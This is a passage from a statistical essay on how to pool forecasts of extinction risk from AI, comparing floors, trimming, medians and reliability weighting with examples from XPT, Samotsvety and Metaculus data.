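The lowest floor affects about 15 people, seven of whom answered zero. On the smooth curve, the 0.01% floor affects about 32 people and the 0.1% floor about 45, more than a quarter of the panel. The 0.1% floor therefore overrides a substantial minority, not only outliers, and the pooled forecast is then above the median answer of about 1%.

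Discarding low answers has a much larger effect than clipping them. Satopää and colleagues describe a rule from Allard and colleagues that discards probabilities outside set limits, such as 0.1% and 99.9%. Applying those limits to the smooth curve would leave about 118 of the 163 people and give a pooled forecast of roughly 3.4%. All the discarded answers would be low ones, because nobody in the XPT put the probability of extinction from AI above 92%.

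A floor that has little effect on forecasts for 2100 can have a large effect on those for an earlier date. For 2030, a floor of 0.01% would replace the answers of at least half the superforecasters and raise their median a hundredfold. Hadshar reports a 200-fold gap between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median. The floor would shrink that gap to a factor of two, and a reader who saw only the clipped data would think the two groups nearly agreed.

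### Grounds for choosing a floor

The easiest floor to defend is one that the answer format has already set. An analyst comparing the XPT with a Metaculus question that accepted nothing below 0.1% can raise any lower XPT answers to 0.1%. This makes the comparison fair by giving both panels the same minimum, without implying that 0.1% is the lowest reasonable belief. The same argument doesn't justify a floor for the XPT alone, because its form accepted at least one answer of one in 100 billion.

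An analyst could also base the floor on how often extreme forecasts turn out to be wrong. If events that people called one in a million had happened once in a thousand times, the analyst could raise any estimate below 0.1% to 0.1%. The available records don't support such a calculation for rare events. With only 38 resolved XPT questions from the Forecasting Research Institute, the lowest possible upper limit on the true rate would be nearly 8%, and a floor that high would replace most panelists' answers.

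A floor based on the error rates in the quiz experiments from the 1970s would be at least 4%. That is absurdly high for extinction, and the same floor would apply to asteroids and any other disaster. The quizzes cast doubt on whether people can reliably distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million, so an analyst could set a floor somewhere in that range, but they don't show where.

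The best argument for a floor is that a sceptic's reasoning may be flawed, which sets a minimum for the sceptic's overall estimate. Each of the three floors is the product of two judgments:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of extinction if it is | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | One in a million |

For informal arguments about the future of AI, the first row seems more realistic than the third. The second column, the chance of extinction if the sceptics are wrong, is harder to fill in because it is close to what the panel met to estimate. The analyst could use the median of the rest of the panel, which is about 1%. The floor would then depend less on the analyst's own judgment, but the majority's opinion would help determine how the minority's forecasts are adjusted.

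Researchers who simulate their own data can know the correct limits for an estimate in advance. *Orthogonal machine learning for conditional odds and risk ratios* (2026), a statistics paper, tests methods on simulated data whose true outcome probabilities lie between 5% and 95%, and moves any estimate outside that range to the nearest limit. The paper also keeps its estimates of each subject's chance of receiving a treatment between 1% and 99%, but only to keep the calculation stable. An analyst who clips extinction forecasts just to avoid an infinite logarithm has a similar purpose. Any floor above zero would prevent the infinity, so that purpose can't justify choosing 0.1% over one in a million.

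### Objections and replies

Floors on extinction questions nearly always raise the pooled forecast. Analysts usually respond by setting a matching ceiling, so that a floor of 0.01% comes with a ceiling of 99.99%. The rule then treats extinction and survival symmetrically, which matters if the analyst applies it to many kinds of question. For the XPT, the ceiling would have no effect because the highest answer was 92%.

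A stricter symmetry would place the floor and the ceiling at the same distance from the panel's centre. If the centre is 1% and the floor is a factor of 100 below it in odds, the ceiling is at about 50%. At most eight people answered above 50%, so even this ceiling would have a small effect. Lowering all their answers to 50% would reduce the pooled odds by no more than about 11%, whereas the floor of 0.01% raises the pooled estimate by at least two-thirds compared with the default rule in aggutils. The ceiling would also override the pessimists' answers for no reason except balance.

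A floor can only raise estimates, but this can be justified, since an allowance for error should raise a very small estimate. The floor corrects a one-sided mistake if the sceptics have not made that allowance, but introduces one if they have. The analyst can find out only by asking them, which is seldom possible after a survey has closed.

The strongest objection to a floor is that it discards information. If log-odds measure the strength of evidence, as in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, then with a floor of 0.01%, evidence against extinction can lower the odds of a forecaster who starts at 1% by at most a factor of about 100. If one argument has already brought the forecaster to the floor, a second, independent argument of equal strength doesn't change the recorded estimate.

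In the example of the monster under one of three beds, a floor of 1% on each answer would lower the pooled probability for the third bed from about 94.6% to about 78%. The two low answers were sound, so raising them to 1% would only discard some of the evidence the two people had seen.

A floor causes the same problem for forecasts of extinction from asteroids. An annual risk of one in a billion is about one in 13 million over 78 years, and a floor of 0.01% would multiply it by nearly 1,300. In the XPT, the median positive answer for extinction from natural causes was 0.005%, so this floor would raise the answers of more than half the panel, even though small estimates are well supported on this subject. A floor therefore has to fit the question. Anyone who wants one for AI but not for asteroids needs to show that arguments about AI are less secure, which is plausible because no geological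 record limits how wrong they could be.

Critics can also say that the floor is just the analyst's opinion, entered into the pool many times. In the smooth-curve estimates, an analyst who sets the floor at 0.1% instead of one in a million raises the pooled estimate from 0.39% to 1.3%. Few individual forecasters could move it that far. The more worried someone already is about AI, the more reasonable they will probably find the higher floor.

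An analyst who sets no floor still has to use judgment in treating the zeros, and the treatments in the earlier table give results from 0.12% to 0.44%. That analyst also accepts whatever limit the form imposed. Analysts who do set a floor can at least keep the result from influencing their choice by fixing the floor before they see the answers. They can also report the two judgments behind it, the chance of a flaw and the chance of extinction if there is one, so that readers who disagree with either number can work out their own floor.

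Reporting the pool at several floors is more useful than defending a single one. For the XPT, showing 0.39%, 0.75% and 1.3% side by side would make it clear that the answer depends heavily on how seriously readers take estimates below 0.1%. These figures should come with the number of answers each floor raises, because raising 15 answers is a much smaller intervention than raising 45. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, but says it is unclear how to detect and handle outliers, and advises also giving the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

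Those percentiles would also show that the choice of floor matters far less than the disagreement among the forecasters. The choice changes the estimate by a factor of about three, which is enough to matter for a headline figure but small compared with the 22-fold gap that Grilo found between the arithmetic and geometric means for AI. Anyone who wants exact figures instead of the ranges above can apply each floor to the individual forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's public data files.

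## Trimming, medians and weighting by reliability

To set a floor, the analyst must decide how small a believable probability can be. Trimming, winsorizing and the median avoid that decision because they limit an answer's influence based on its rank in the panel. These methods can still give very different results. Suppose ten people put the probability of extinction at 0, one in a million, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The geometric mean of odds is 0, the median is 1.5% and the arithmetic mean is 8.8%.

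Trimming discards the same number of answers from each end before pooling:

| Discarded from each end | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.8% |
| One | 0.36% | 4.8% |
| Two | 0.70% | 3.0% |
| Three | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Four | 1.4% | 1.5% |

As more answers are trimmed, the geometric mean rises and the arithmetic mean falls until they almost meet at the median. Heavy trimming makes the choice between the two means unimportant because it removes the extreme answers that make them differ. Light trimming leaves most of the difference, and with one answer removed from each end, the arithmetic mean is still 13 times the geometric mean.

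Winsorizing keeps all ten people but moves the most extreme answers inward. The zero becomes one in a million, the 50% becomes 20%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.24%. This is lower than the trimmed result because the person who wrote zero still counts as a sceptic. But the person who wrote one in a million now determines two of the ten answers. If that person had written one in a billion, the winsorized pool would have fallen by a factor of 4, and the trimmed pool by a factor of 2.4.

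An outer answer affects the median only through which side of the middle it is on. According to the course text *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, the median resists outliers, is the same on an ordinary scale and a log scale, and uses the data less efficiently than a mean does. With an even number of answers, the scale matters slightly, since the midpoint of 1% and 2% is 1.5% in probability and 1.4% in log-odds. If everyone's errors in log-odds followed the same bell curve, a large panel would need about 57% more people for its median to be as precise as its mean.

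A median can also move suddenly when a panel is split into two groups. If 11 people say 0.1% and 10 say 25%, the median is 0.1%, but it jumps to 25% if one person switches from 0.1% to 25%. The same switch raises the geometric mean of odds only from 1.6% to 2.1%.

### Why equal trimming leaves a long low tail

Discarding the highest and lowest answers from the ten-person panel removes the zero, but the next-lowest answer, one in a million, is still far from the rest. It is 4.2 orders of magnitude below the panel's median in odds, while the highest remaining answer, 20%, is only 1.2 above it. The four remaining answers above the median are a combined 2.8 orders of magnitude above it, so the one-in-a-million answer outweighs all four together. Discarding that answer too, and nothing more from the top, would raise the pooled forecast from 0.36% to 1.2%.

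Trimming also fails completely if the panel has more zeros than the rule removes. A second zero in the ten-person panel would survive the removal of one answer from each end and make the geometric mean zero again. In the XPT, discarding 5% of answers from each end would remove the lowest eight of the 163 answers on AI, which is just enough to cover the seven zeros. On nuclear war, where 10 of 161 people answered zero, the same rule would leave two zeros and a pooled forecast of zero. If the analyst pooled the 88 superforecasters' answers on AI separately, the rule would also leave two of their six zeros.

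Winsorizing at the 5th and 95th percentiles, as Sevilla suggested, has the same weakness. The 5th percentile of all the answers on nuclear war is zero, so winsorizing would leave the zeros unchanged.

### The Samotsvety forecasts

Removing just two answers can change a pooled forecast substantially. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) asked eight forecasters for the risk of dying from a nuclear explosion in London in the next month. The group pooled their answers using the geometric mean of odds and got 24 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) without the lowest and highest forecasts, and 3.1 with all eight.

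The two omitted forecasts were 0.0001 and 112.5 micromorts. The higher one is less than five times the published estimate of 24, while the lower one is 240,000 times smaller than it. The rule dropped one forecast from each end, but nearly all of its effect came from dropping the low one.

Samotsvety said it preferred the trimmed figure because the outliers were extreme. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves some room for choosing a method after seeing the forecasts, and here the choice changed the estimate almost eightfold. The outcome can't settle which figure was better, because under both estimates it was almost certain that no bomb would fall on London that month, and none did.

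Six months later, the group used the same rule for forecasts about AI. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe before sufficiently advanced AI exists. The 11 individual forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Including the two discarded forecasts would raise the pooled estimate only to about 27%, because neither was extremely far from the others in log-odds. Trimming would make a much larger difference if one forecaster had answered one in ten billion.

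Even after trimming, one forecaster can noticeably shift a small panel's pooled estimate. In an October update to its nuclear forecasts, Samotsvety (2022) warned that its estimates were fairly sensitive to each forecast because it had so few.

### Other ways to trim

Much of the research on trimming concerns the arithmetic mean. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, address the underconfidence that arises in a linear pool when its members disagree widely. They propose exterior trimming, which removes the forecasts with the lowest and highest averages to make the pool narrower and better calibrated. For overconfident crowds, they propose interior trimming, which removes moderate forecasts. They tested these methods on surveys of professional forecasters' economic predictions.

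Forecasts of a quantity such as inflation can widen the pool's spread by being either too low or too high. The arithmetic mean of extinction forecasts, however, depends almost entirely on the high answers, so exterior trimming mainly removes the influence of pessimists and lowers the ten-person panel's mean from 8.8% to 4.8%. When the same rule is applied to log-odds, it mainly removes the influence of sceptics. Readers therefore can't tell which way the estimate moved if an analyst reports only that they "trimmed the outliers".

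*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, the highest-density trimmed mean, which averages the forecasts within the shortest interval that contains a chosen share of them. It can discard more forecasts from one end than from the other, so it seems well suited to a panel with one long tail.

With tiny probabilities, the result depends on whether the analyst measures the interval's length in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose the analyst keeps five of the panel's ten answers. In percentage points, the shortest interval containing five answers runs from 0 to 1%, and their arithmetic mean is 0.22%. In log-odds, the shortest interval runs from 1% to 20%, and the geometric mean of odds is 4.7%. The sceptics' answers are close together in percentage points but spread over many orders of magnitude on the log-odds scale, where the rule discards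 all of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's software measures the interval in ordinary percentages and, according to the manual by Hickman and Jacobs, discards 10% of the forecasts by default. For this panel, that removes only the 50% forecast and gives 4.2%. The software also offers a "softened" mean, which trims only the lowest forecasts when the arithmetic mean is below 50% and only the highest when it is above. The manual recommends this for crowds with some overconfident forecasters. On an extinction question, it would nearly always discard the lowest answers and keep the highest. For the ten-person panel it gives 9.8%, which is higher than the untrimmed arithmetic mean.

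### Tests on resolved questions

The Metaculus comparison that Sevilla relied on scored several pooling methods on 847 resolved questions. The table shows each method's average logarithmic score, where lower is better. In the second column, people who had updated their forecasts recently were given more weight.

| Pool | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.409 | 0.370 |
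| Median | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.438 | 0.392 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best in both columns, but weighting mattered more than the choice of formula. Switching from the median to the geometric mean improved the score by about 0.01, while giving recent forecasts more weight improved every method by about 0.04 or more.

On a later set of 330 questions, with recency weights, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.290, the median 0.294 and the arithmetic mean 0.310. The geometric mean's lead over the median adds up to only about 1.3 points over all 330 questions. The geometric mean loses 0.7 points to the median whenever an event happens to which it gave half the median's probability, so two such events would have erased its lead.

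Metaculus then recorded nothing below 1%, so the four lowest answers in the ten-person panel would all have become 1% there. The geometric mean of odds, which won the test under that limit, would have been 3.4% for this panel, more than twice the median. Without the limit, the geometric mean of odds is zero.

A second set of tests allowed lower answers. Powell and colleagues compared the methods by Brier score on 462 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, with an average of about 500 forecasters per question. They fitted the parameters of the more complex methods on some of the questions and tested the methods on others.

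| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.098 |
| Arithmetic mean of the middle fifth | 0.084 |
| Highest-density trimmed mean, keeping half | 0.073 |
| Average log-odds | 0.063 |
| Extremized arithmetic mean | 0.061 |
| Arithmetic mean of the five best forecasters | 0.054 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | 0.046 |

Powell and colleagues found that averaging log-odds did much better than trimming. The mean of the middle fifth of forecasts, which is close to a median, had an error a third larger. But they had first moved every forecast 0.1% of the way towards 50%, which turned each zero into 0.05%. So this test, too, used a version of log-odds averaging in which no single forecaster can pull the pool down very far. With the same adjustment, the ten-person panel's pooled forecast is 1.2%.

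The other results suggest that averaging log-odds succeeded for a reason that has little to do with tiny forecasts. An arithmetic mean does nearly as well, or slightly better, once it is moved further from the middle. The crowd's ordinary averages were too close to the middle on these questions, and averaging log-odds partly corrects that because it usually gives a more extreme result. The same correction may do harm on extinction, because about 20% of the events in these questions happened, while the starting point for extinction is much lower and some of the answers may already be far too extreme.

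The ranking of methods also changed with the subject. On 500 general-knowledge statements, the highest-density trimmed mean scored 0.131 and average log-odds 0.135, while the five best forecasters and the extremized mean each scored 0.107. All these comparisons support using past accuracy where a record exists, but they cannot establish how much influence an answer of one in a million should have.

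### Estimating the belief behind an answer

Trimming treats an answer as either fully valid or worthless. A statistical model can instead allow for the possibility that low answers contain more noise. Suppose that a person's answer, in log-odds, is a belief plus an error that comes from rounding, guesswork and the answer format. The panel's beliefs are centred on *m* and have variance τ², while the error has variance σ². If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the belief behind an answer *a* is

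$$\hat b = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(a-m)$$

The estimate stays close to the answer when the error is small and moves towards the centre of the panel as the error grows, because an answer with a large error carries little information.

Suppose the centre is −2 (about 1%) and beliefs typically differ from it by one order of magnitude, so τ² is 1. Suppose also that the error variance is 0.25 for answers of 1% or more and grows by 0.5 for every order of magnitude below that. An answer of one in a million is four orders of magnitude below 1%, so its error variance is 2.25. The fraction in the formula is then 1/3.25, or 0.31, and the estimated log-odds are −2 − 0.31 × 4, or about −3.23.

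| Answer | Error variance | Estimated belief |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 12% |
| 1% | 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.27% |
| 0.01% | 1.25 | 0.13% |
| One in a million | 2.25 | 0.06% |
| One in a billion | 3.75 | 0.03% |
| Zero | No limit | 0.01% |

Averaging the estimated log-odds for the whole ten-person panel gives 0.92%. The answer of zero needs no separate rule, because the estimated belief approaches 0.01% as the answer falls. Lower answers always lead to lower estimates, so nobody can raise the pooled forecast by becoming more sceptical.

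The result depends on how quickly the errors grow, which nobody has measured for extinction forecasts. If the variance grew by 0.25 per order of magnitude, the pool would be 0.48%. If it grew by 1, the pool would be 1.4%. If it instead grew with the square of the distance below 1%, sufficiently low answers would count as higher beliefs than moderately low ones, and a zero would count as 1%.

Unlike inverse-variance weighting, this model estimates what each person believes and then weights all the beliefs equally, so a sceptic's corrected estimate counts as much as anyone else's.

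Weighting by reliability should also treat a careful sceptic differently from a careless one. If someone who says one in a million has a typical error of only a quarter of an order of magnitude, their estimated belief is about one in 580,000. Researchers could learn who is careful by asking each question twice in different formats. If the two errors are independent, the average squared difference between a person's answers, measured in orders of magnitude, is twice the error variance. Someone who says one in a million and later one in ten million has an estimated variance of 0.5. Someone who says 2% and then 1 in 30 million has an estimated variance of nearly 17, or a typical error of four orders of magnitude. A single pair of answers gives a poor estimate, so researchers would need to average over several questions.

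Consistency alone does not make a forecast accurate, because a person can give one in a million in every format and be wrong each time.

### Weights from test questions

Analysts can measure experts' accuracy directly with test questions that have known answers. They have used the results to set weights in studies of nuclear safety, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes measures of forecasting skill that organisers can use to weight forecasters or select a smaller crowd. Darden's *Too many expert opinions in the bunch*, a plain-language account of the research on trimmed pools, also advises choosing experts using historical data.

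For tiny probabilities, the best test questions would be about events whose frequencies researchers already know from large records, such as being struck by lightning or giving birth to quadruplets. Asking for the frequency itself avoids having to wait to see whether thousands of rare events happen. The error in each answer can be measured in orders of magnitude. With 20 questions, an analyst could estimate someone's typical error to within about 16%, which is easily enough to distinguish a typical error of 0.5 orders of magnitude from one of 1.5.

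Suppose two people with those typical errors forecast extinction, one at 1% and the other at one in a million. Inverse-variance weighting gives the more accurate person 90% of the weight and the other 10%.

| More accurate on the test questions | Pool |
|---|---|
| The person who says 1% | 0.40% |
| Neither | 0.01% |
| The person who says one in a million | 1 in 400,000 |

The two forecasts are the same in every row, but the pooled forecast varies by a factor of about 1,600. The weights come from evidence about the forecasters, so this method can increase the influence of someone who gives a low estimate as easily as reduce it.

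A test of how well people estimate the frequency of lightning deaths would identify those who confuse one in a thousand with one in a million, but not those with a poor understanding of AI. Judging whether an AI system could kill everyone is a very different task. Forecasting questions about AI progress are closer to the subject, but the XPT found almost no correlation between accuracy on its resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk. Weighting its participants by that accuracy would therefore be unlikely to move the pooled forecast consistently in either direction.

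Some forecasters weight forecasts by effort instead. The member who compiled Samotsvety's AI forecasts gave most weight to people with good judgment who had spent a lot of time on the subject, and little weight to Metaculus forecasts about AI, guessing that fewer than a fifth of those forecasters had done as much work as reading one long report on the risk. Effort is a reasonable guide to who knows the arguments. But weighting by effort also favours people who were worried enough to spend years on AI risk in the first place, so it could raise the pooled estimate even if the extra work had taught them nothing.

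### Medians in current reports

The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians. It does so for its XPT and LEAP results and in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The 2026 Automated AI Risk Outlook takes an unweighted median of forecasts from four AI models.

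The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, which is the same as the arithmetic mean after trimming the highest and lowest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports four model forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050, with a low of 1.5%, a high of 7.5% and a median of 6%. The arithmetic mean is therefore 5.25%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 4.5%. The choice of pooling method matters little here, but if the lowest forecast had been one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds would have been about 0.08%.

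The institute's "unweighted" result still gives some models no weight. It includes only the four eligible models with the highest scores on a general index of AI capability, with one allowed from each model family. The institute also runs a forecasting benchmark that could supply weights based on accuracy. Equal weights are still defensible, because accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions may be a poor guide to accuracy about a catastrophe in 2050. Models would also suit the repeated-question method, since they can answer the same question in many formats without getting tired.

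One disadvantage of medians is that they don't add up. Suppose three people divide the risk of catastrophe between two causes that can't both happen:

| | First cause | Second cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Person B | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Person C | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 6% |

The medians for the two causes add up to 2%, but the median total is 6%. Readers who subtract the median for AI from the median for all causes may get a number that matches no forecaster's view of the remaining risk. Arithmetic means avoid this problem because the means for the two causes, 2.3% each, add up to the mean total of 4.7%, apart from rounding.

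### The well-informed minority

A more serious objection is that medians and trimming ignore people who know something the rest of the panel does not. In both the earlier lottery and virus stories, one person in ten disagrees with the rest, and the median is one in a hundred million. That estimate is right for the lottery but ten million times too low for the virus.

Satopää makes a general version of this argument in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*. Means, medians and trimmed means always fall between the lowest and highest forecasts. If the forecasters have different information, the ideal pool would combine all of it, and the result could lie outside that range. Two people with independent evidence against extinction might each say 0.1% when their combined evidence justifies 0.01%.

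People can give extreme answers without being well informed, so the analyst needs another way to find those who are. One way is to ask everyone what they expect others to say. Powell and colleagues describe research that used this approach on questions such as the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that it is Harrisburg can often guess that others will say Philadelphia, whereas people who say Philadelphia tend to expect others to agree. Someone who gives an answer they expect to be in the minority may therefore be better informed than the majority.

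The XPT collected similar predictions for its reciprocal scoring. These predictions would probably be less useful for finding the informed minority there, because participants had spent months reading one another's arguments. A sceptic who estimated one in a million and a pessimist who estimated 50% would both have known that most of the panel disagreed.

Powell and colleagues propose a method that needs no extra questions. A small group far from the majority makes the distribution of forecasts lopsided, or skewed, and past questions can show whether such groups tended to be right. Their formula is

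$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + c\,\gamma^{1/3}$$

Here μ is the arithmetic mean and γ measures how much more skewed the forecasts are than expected from their mean and spread. The analyst estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from resolved questions. A positive *c* moves the pool towards the minority, and a negative *c* moves it away. On the geopolitical questions *c* was positive, and with the adjustment the pool was on the correct side of 50% for 95% of questions, up from 91%. One of the largest changes was to the forecast of whether Viktor Yanukovych would lose the presidency of Ukraine before 10 May 2014.

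This is good evidence that minorities can deserve extra weight, but the formula does not transfer to extinction. As a rule of thumb, it needs at least 30 resolved questions with 30 forecasts each, and extinction has no resolved questions. The published values, roughly −1, 4 and 2, would turn the ten-person panel's arithmetic mean of 8.8% into about one in 140,000, mostly because they push every low average much lower. The formula also works with ordinary probabilities, so it would give almost the same result whether the second-lowest person had said 0.1% or one in a trillion, and it can't help decide which of those answers reflects knowledge.

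A minority can gain influence more directly by sharing its evidence. In the virus story, the tenth person could show the others the database entry, and the median would rise to about one in ten without any special weights. In the XPT, months of argument changed people's estimates little. The people with the lowest and highest estimates may have had good evidence that was hard to convey, but neither group had anything that the rest of the panel found as conclusive as a database entry.
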